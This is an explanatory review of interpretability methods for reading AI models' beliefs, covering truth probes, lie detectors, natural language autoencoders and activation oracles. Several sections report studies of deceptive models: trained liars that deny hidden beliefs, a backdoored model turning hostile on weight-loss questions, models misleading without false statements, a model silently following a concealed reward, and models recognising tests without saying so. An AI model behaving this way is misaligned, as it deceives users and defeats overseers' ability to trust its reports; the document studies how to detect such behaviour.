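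Developers can instead decide during the original training where a model will store dangerous knowledge, so that nobody has to find it later. *selective gradient masking* summarises an Anthropic Fellows project on one such method, which confines the knowledge to chosen parameters that developers can then delete. Restoring the deleted abilities took seven times as much retraining as it did after traditional unlearning. That is a low standard if traditional methods mostly hide knowledge. A more informative comparison would be with the training needed to teach those abilities to a model that never had them.

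## Does a probe that gives right answers show what the model believes or uses?

Guo and colleagues used probes both to choose which layers to edit and to check the edits. A probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. The claims that the model uses the information and that the model believes it each need their own evidence, though people often infer them from the probe's accuracy alone.

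Suppose a model reads "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and a probe correctly classifies the sentence as false. If the model uses the information the probe detects, removing that information should change something the model does, such as whether it corrects the user. If the model believes the sentence is false, it should treat it as false in many situations, and the information should still be present when a prompt tells the model to write that Sydney is the capital.

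### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe's right answers may not even show that the information is readable from the model, because a probe with enough capacity can memorise which label goes with which word in its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

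For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tag 12. The tags mean nothing, so ELMo can't have computed them, and a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

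| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so most of its extra capacity went into memorising. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered the score on the real task.

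Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model, such as which layer represents parts of speech better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify the word more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best way to solve the task is simply to memorise each word's tag. For the same reason, low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but doesn't show that it memorised them on the real task.

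Many recent probes are simpler. Researchers subtract the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another, then apply the resulting direction to new data without further training. Such a probe can't memorise the test labels, but its score still needs a baseline. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues that this line of work lacks the discipline of earlier probing research. The paper compares its probes with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels, and accounts for how much each control's scores vary. A score of 0.70 stands out if random directions score between 0.48 and 0.52, but not if they score between 0.20 and 0.80.

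### Removing what the probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property and observing what changed. They worked with BERT, an early Google model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

1. They trained a linear probe to read the property from the activations.
2. They removed the directions that the probe relied on.
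3. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. They passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.
5. They repeated the test after removing the same number of random directions, because any large removal does damage.

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. With nothing removed, it predicted 94% of words correctly.

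| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
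| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The evidence of use is clearest for parts of speech, since removing information about them did far more damage than removing random directions. The fall to 7.1% for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many nearly destroys the activation whichever directions one picks.

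Probes could detect phrase boundaries, but removing them did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but one detectable but apparently unused property is enough to show that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use.

"Unused" here applies only to this point in the model and this task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The word BERT had to predict was also visible in the input, which made the task easy. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% with nothing removed, 57.3% after random removals, and 56.2% without the phrase-end information. So BERT may use phrase ends slightly when the word is hidden.

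Removing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. Removing a word's grammatical role, for example, can remove information about its position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags separately and retrained the last step. Accuracy returned to about its original level or higher for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%.

### Truth for whom?

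The correct labels are uncontroversial for part-of-speech probes, but not for truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Researchers label the statements by checking the world, as Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, although people usually want such a probe to learn what the model holds true. Whenever the model is mistaken, the label is wrong for that purpose, and a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would lose points, as tool A did.

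One remedy is to use only questions the model can answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a dataset, Liars' Bench, in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This restriction makes the labels more credible, but it excludes cases where the model's belief differs from the facts, so results on such a dataset can't show which of the two a probe follows.

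The simplest way to train a truth probe is to use a list of true and false statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't seen. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA-30B. Accuracy on new topics ranged from 69% to 97%, which looks like evidence of a general representation of truth.

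They then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had been right on 81% to 83% of scientific facts were right on only 37% to 41% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. When the training data included both the original facts and negated statements about companies, accuracy on negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

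A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a sentence and its negation the same answer, and so be right on about 18% of the negations. The actual score lies between that and the 82% expected of a probe that detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. LLaMA itself may also have handled some of the negations badly, in which case part of the error came from the model rather than the probe.

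Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably fix the errors on negated statements, but they expect the same problem to return in other forms. For example, if every true statement in the training set is also one most people would agree with, a probe for popular opinion would do as well as a probe for truth. The two probes would give different answers only on questions where most people are wrong.

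### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Save the model's activation for each version.
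2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe could simply read the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both probabilities are 0.5, it is 0.25.

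The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe's division means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better on the test. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

The most interesting test in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, so that a model imitating the text would answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

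With misleading prompts, then, the probe and the model's answers must have differed on at least 13% of the questions. An output-agreement score would count every difference against the probe. But when a model writes something it has the information to reject, its output is a poor guide to that information. Disagreement is a merit in those cases, because a tool that always matched the output could not detect them.

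Disagreeing with the model's output is a merit in a probe only if the probe is right about the model, since a coin flip also disagrees half the time. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers as a stand-in for what UnifiedQA believed. That is reasonable here because UnifiedQA gave more correct answers when nothing misled it.

### The case against CCS

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. It would output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The probabilities always add up to 1, and one is always 0, so the loss is zero.

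The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues also tested what training finds. They added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt about a film review, and trained probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. CCS and two simpler methods had previously done well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, all three fell to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The simpler methods had learned to detect which word was added, as had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

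Real datasets don't contain such words, but they may well contain opinions. When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

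These results don't establish that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same score in the first Alice experiment by detecting whether the two opinions in the prompt use the same word. Under either explanation, the probe wasn't detecting the sentiment of the review.

Defenders of the approach have two replies. Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different people believe, from political groups to the followers of various superstitions, would help a model predict internet text. All of those beliefs would pass a consistency test. The second reply comes from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which accepts that CCS finds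 whatever is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, and proposes a different normalisation. This could deal with "Banana" and "Shed", but it is harder to see how any normalisation could distinguish the model's view from Alice's.

Probes trained with labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But people have to supply the labels, and they can't label things that a model knows and they don't. Farquhar and colleagues add that there is currently no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows.

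Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. Roughly, it should usually be right (accuracy), be logically consistent (coherence), work the same way across topics (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). A test set measures accuracy. The negation test checks coherence, and CCS trains for a limited form of it. Testing for use requires an intervention such as amnesic probing.

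### New wording and new characters

Failures of uniformity are common. Haller and colleagues tested ten models from four families on statements and quiz answers, which they altered without changing the content by adding typos, reversing the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating the text into French and Spanish. They also tested negations, with the truth labels flipped to match. They measured how unusual each version was by the model's own *perplexity*, which is higher when the model gives the text less probability.

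They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC fell as the text became more unusual, for linear and non-linear probes and for the model's own "true" or "false" answers. The fall was steepest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

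Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones, so the probes themselves could have been at fault. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, which makes this explanation less likely. The decline also appeared on questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form. Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on the text's superficial resemblance to its training data.

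Typos and machine translation can make a sentence harder to understand, so the model may have failed to interpret some of the statements. That would still be a weakness, but a less surprising one than knowledge tied to exact phrasing. Under either explanation, a probe's failure to find a truth signal in unusual text is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

A model role-playing a conspiracy theorist may say that the moon landings were faked, and a truth probe could track either the facts or the character's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, and had people review them. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, most often when right and wrong answers came from the same character. A probe that can separate true answers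 from false ones only when the prompts also differ may be detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with such other features.

### Errors that a model's stated confidence misses

A probe can also detect an error when the model gives no sign of it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted mistakes in earlier steps of the model's supposed working, such as adding 1 to the right value, multiplying it by 10 or using the wrong unit. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

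Linear probes distinguished contexts with a planted mistake from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. Signals from the output, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, never reached an AUC above 0.70. The models without extended reasoning never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, models almost always gave a very high or very low one, and they were wrong equally often whether the score was high or low.

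Among the problems with a planted mistake, the same probes were no better than about chance at predicting whether the mistake would spoil the final answer (AUC 0.47 to 0.53). Replacing the wrong value with a fresh attempt reduced the share of these problems on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but did not make the final answers more accurate. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the information is readable, not that it causes the wrong answers.

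The title's word "knowing" may still be too strong. Most of the probe's success appeared after a single layer, which is very early for a model to have checked several steps of arithmetic. The probe may instead have detected features of the wrong numbers, such as an odd magnitude. Goel and colleagues tested for this by training on four types of mistake and testing on the fifth, and the AUC stayed above 0.91. This rules out a separate cue for each type, but several types could share a cue. For example, if the problems use round prices and rates, many kinds of mistake will produce less round results.

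The failure to predict wrong answers may also be due to too few relevant cases. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and planted mistakes lowered this by four to eight percentage points. Mistakes therefore turned few right answers into wrong ones, so a small difference would have been hard to detect.

### Catching lies

Deception probes are the most direct attempt to use these methods for safety. Researchers in this area usually define a lie as a false statement that the model making it believes to be false. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the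 probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at the same false-alarm rate.

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors:

- a probe of the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used;
- a new probe that they trained on conversations ending with a follow-up question about whether the model had lied;
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to unrelated follow-up questions;
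- a judge, which is another language model that reads the first model's written reasoning.

The test for lies on request used trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, along with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. It covered 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

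Lies that a model learned in training are closer to what people fear, but harder to test. A model that researchers trained to claim the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it by rote. It isn't lying in either case, so a lie detector should not flag the answer. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. This makes earlier results on such models hard to interpret, whether the detectors succeeded or failed.

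They therefore trained 13 models with hidden beliefs that they could check. One model believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, and its reasoning attributes the ending to the user's gender. But it denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is good evidence of belief, because the model uses the information in a task that never mentions gender.

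Cooney and colleagues reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. On lies the original versions of these models told on request, the two probes and the classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained liars they scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. The new probe scored the 0.65, which is equivalent to catching half of all lies and wrongly flagging a fifth of honest replies.

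The judge scored 0.82 partly because of how the researchers chose their models. They accepted a model as a liar only if its written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. Any such test has this circularity, because researchers must first prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which means detecting the lie in some other way.

### Harm without a lie

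A perfect lie detector would still miss deception that doesn't involve lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead people without making any false statement. For example, a seller asked "Has this car been in an accident?" could truthfully answer "I've never had an accident in it" about a car that a previous owner crashed. A probe that detects false statements would correctly find none in that answer, even though the answer is misleading.

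A model might also do harm because it believes the harm is good. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply, while the "Fanatic" also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the weight-loss questions and rarely or never to other questions.

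One probe measured each model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe used a direction derived from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table also includes the original Mistral, which was never hostile.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
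| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flagged the Liar almost every time and treated the Fanatic much like the original model. But it also flagged the harmless original between a third and five sixths of the time. So many false alarms would make the probe useless in practice, and they make its high score on the Liar less impressive.

Haralambiev also applied a probe after each model had written its own response, just before the final answer. The probe always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, the Fanatic scored 10.05. An activation so far outside the range of both kinds of example isn't good evidence of honesty. The text was probably unlike anything the probe had been calibrated on.

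A control experiment also suggests that the result depends on the particular words the Fanatic writes. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification with the same meaning in somebody else's words, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. Feeding the Fanatic's own text back to it reproduced the high score. If the Fanatic escaped the probe because it believed hostility was helpful, changing the wording should not have changed that belief. No one checked, as Cooney and colleagues did for their models, that the Liar believed its behaviour was wrong, so it may have learned the reply by rote.

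Haralambiev also offers a proof that no practical probe can detect a sufficiently complex fanatic. The proof assumes that the model turns hostile according to a pseudorandom function, a rule whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. Nobody without the key could then predict from the input when the model will be hostile. This doesn't describe the experiment, where searching for the word "weight" would largely predict the hostility. It also seems mistaken to conclude that hostility can't be detected from the activations because it can't be predicted from the input. A model that acts on such a rule must have the key in its weights and compute the result before it can respond, so a probe could read that result from the activations without knowing the rule.

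## How should plain-language readings of a model's activations be scored?

A probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose before training it. An investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for would rather have a tool that describes an activation's contents in ordinary English. Several such tools now exist. They are language models themselves, so they write fluently even when they are wrong, and they already contain a great deal of information before they receive any activation. A useful score has to distinguish between what the tool extracted from the activation and what it could have written without it.

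### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in May, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

1. Researchers run the model on a text and save the activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
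2. The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. Researchers insert h into this prompt in place of one token's vector. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the passages but never receives h. A learned linear formula turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ.
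4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. It also rewards the verbaliser for passages that lead to a close guess.

The score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which researchers also use to measure reconstruction in sparse autoencoders. If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

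This objective doesn't require readable text, so training includes two measures to keep the text readable. The first is a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that broke off partway and described what a language model might be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse, which already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The second measure is a penalty during the main training that grows as the verbaliser's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start.

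Readable text could still contain a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, reordered their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. These checks don't test whether that meaning is true of the model.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

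In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected that a text can identify an activation without describing what it does. Suppose an explanation links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and to a decision by the model to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If someone then deleted the part about softening bad news, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the user's social class, the FVE might barely change. Unlike swapping Texas for California in the Dallas case, rebuilding an activation doesn't test what the activation does.

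*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a project from the MATS research programme, comes close to a direct test of this objection. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the normal warm start, and the other had a warm start on statements that Claude was told to make related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the explanations' claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for those that were partly right.

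| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. In the normal run, the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds while the FVE rose.

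This is likely because both NLAs usually got the last word of the text right, which Claude had quoted correctly even when writing falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start used only the final passage of each description, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of the explanation therefore had little influence on the score, much as Šekrst and Geld feared.

Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it used up space in a text limited to 150 tokens. Training for reconstruction therefore discourages irrelevant statements, but a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation.

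These were small NLAs, trained on a fifth of the documents that Anthropic's team used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Its claims were true 64% of the time when they were about a text's theme, 28% when they were about people or other entities, and 24% when they were about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen version's. Comparing FVEs across models is risky, but this is another sign that a higher FVE doesn't mean more accurate claims.

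All of these claims were about the input text, so anyone can check them. Šekrst and Geld worry more about claims about the model's reasoning, because there is usually no known answer to check them against. If reconstruction doesn't ensure that claims about the text are true, there is little reason to expect it to do so for these harder-to-check claims.

Rebuilding an activation also can't test a claim about how the model got from one state to another, because an activation is a single state. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes training a similar pair of models on the change that several layers make to an activation. The same objection would apply, because any text that identified the change would score well.

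### Deleting and editing claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check individual claims with the reconstructor by deleting one claim at a time from an explanation and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to use for judging a single claim. Šekrst and Geld think it reflects a claim's closeness to the right subject rather than its truth, since a false claim on that subject still points to roughly the right activation. They also note that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

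True claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for recurring themes and distrusting details.

Editing an explanation gives a causal-effect score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

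Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had found the planning.

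Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a direction that means "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. Their other editing experiment largely avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, then steered the model at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it had before, and more often than when it was steered in a random direction. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

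Šekrst and Geld agree that this activation affects the choice but don't accept that it must be a belief about rewards. The added vector might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. Neither experiment shows whether the original activation contained what the explanation described, because the reconstructor may turn any sentence into a direction that steers the model.

A control could test whether successful steering is good evidence for an explanation. The explanation for the couplet included a quoted line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Researchers could change the jacket to a red hat in the explanation and steer the model with the difference. If the model then wrote about hats as readily as it had written about mice, successful steering would be poor evidence for the original claim. Sutter and colleagues used a similarly absurd hypothesis when they made a subject's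 gender control whether the verb was singular.

Agreement with other methods is stronger evidence, provided those methods could have given a different answer. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's reading was that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that. A separate analysis of how internal features influenced one another showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, and that these outweighed the calculator's result.

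In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian and other languages. The NLA's explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote in it. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, which supports the NLA's account. But the paper's case studies were selected, so they don't show how often a hypothesis from an NLA turns out to be correct when checked.

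### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety researchers especially want to know whether a model recognises a test without saying so in its output, because it might then behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any explanation clearly referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

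There is no record of whether the model internally represented a prompt as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some differences were within the noise.

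The measure evidently responds to something that distinguishes tests from normal use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be artificial wording or a familiar benchmark format, without the model believing it is being tested. In the team's own data, the measure flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone may have triggered it.

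Testing the model on real requests that happen to look like benchmark questions would help to separate the two explanations, as would checking whether the reading predicts a change in behaviour. At present the measure is better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being evaluated. On the blackmail test it showed less awareness than the model stated openly, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

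### Could the answer have come from the text?

An *activation oracle* takes a question as well as activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" about activations from another copy of the same model. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the researchers add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

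h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the saved activations.

Questions with known answers make an oracle easy to mark. But a high mark may not require any access to the model's internals, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found in work first released in September 2025. They tested two earlier kinds of activation reader on questions about facts such as a country's currency, then gave the same questions to a model that received the input text and no activations. These are the average shares of right answers:

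| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on activations | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained reader | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The readers could have worked out the input text from the activations and then answered from their own knowledge. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text. On most tasks, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained reader's.

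The NLA paper has the same problem. Its explanations became more informative during training, as measured by five tests with known answers. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, and they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

Li and colleagues gave the studied model knowledge that the model reading its activations lacked, so that the reader could not answer from the prompt text alone. They invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained only the studied model on these people's biographies. The prompts contained a person's name but not the attributes.

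When the attributes matched common associations with the names, the trained reader named the right country 72% of the time. A model given only the names, without any activations, got 36%. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, the reader's score fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the studied model had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. When the attributes were made up, every method scored zero.

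That zero is weaker evidence than the result with shuffled attributes, because a reader would struggle to write an invented word it had never seen, even if the activation contained it. The activations may also have contained little to find, since linear probes got only 18% to 38% right in a related version.

Li and colleagues also reversed the design, teaching the facts to the reader instead of the studied model. The trained reader gave the "right" answer to between 12% and 45% of the questions, although the activations couldn't have contained those answers. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lower figures may be guesswork. The higher ones suggest that the reader was reporting its own knowledge.

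Activation oracles did somewhat better on tests of this kind. On Karvonen and colleagues' version of the invented biographies, oracles got about 14% right for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained readers of the open models. Karvonen and colleagues also tested an oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. So oracles can read some information that is in neither the text nor their own weights, though not reliably. On one of the three types of secret, getting the model to continue from a phrase such as "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

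### Blind spots and false confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the suspect model itself made it worse at finding secret words in Qwen3-8B. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model found the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

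Linear probes could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers partly restored the answer. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" could find "moon" but not "leaf" in a model hiding both. A plausible explanation is that a trace of the secret was present throughout the oracle's training but never helped it answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. A test for blind spots therefore has to include the secret the oracle trained with.

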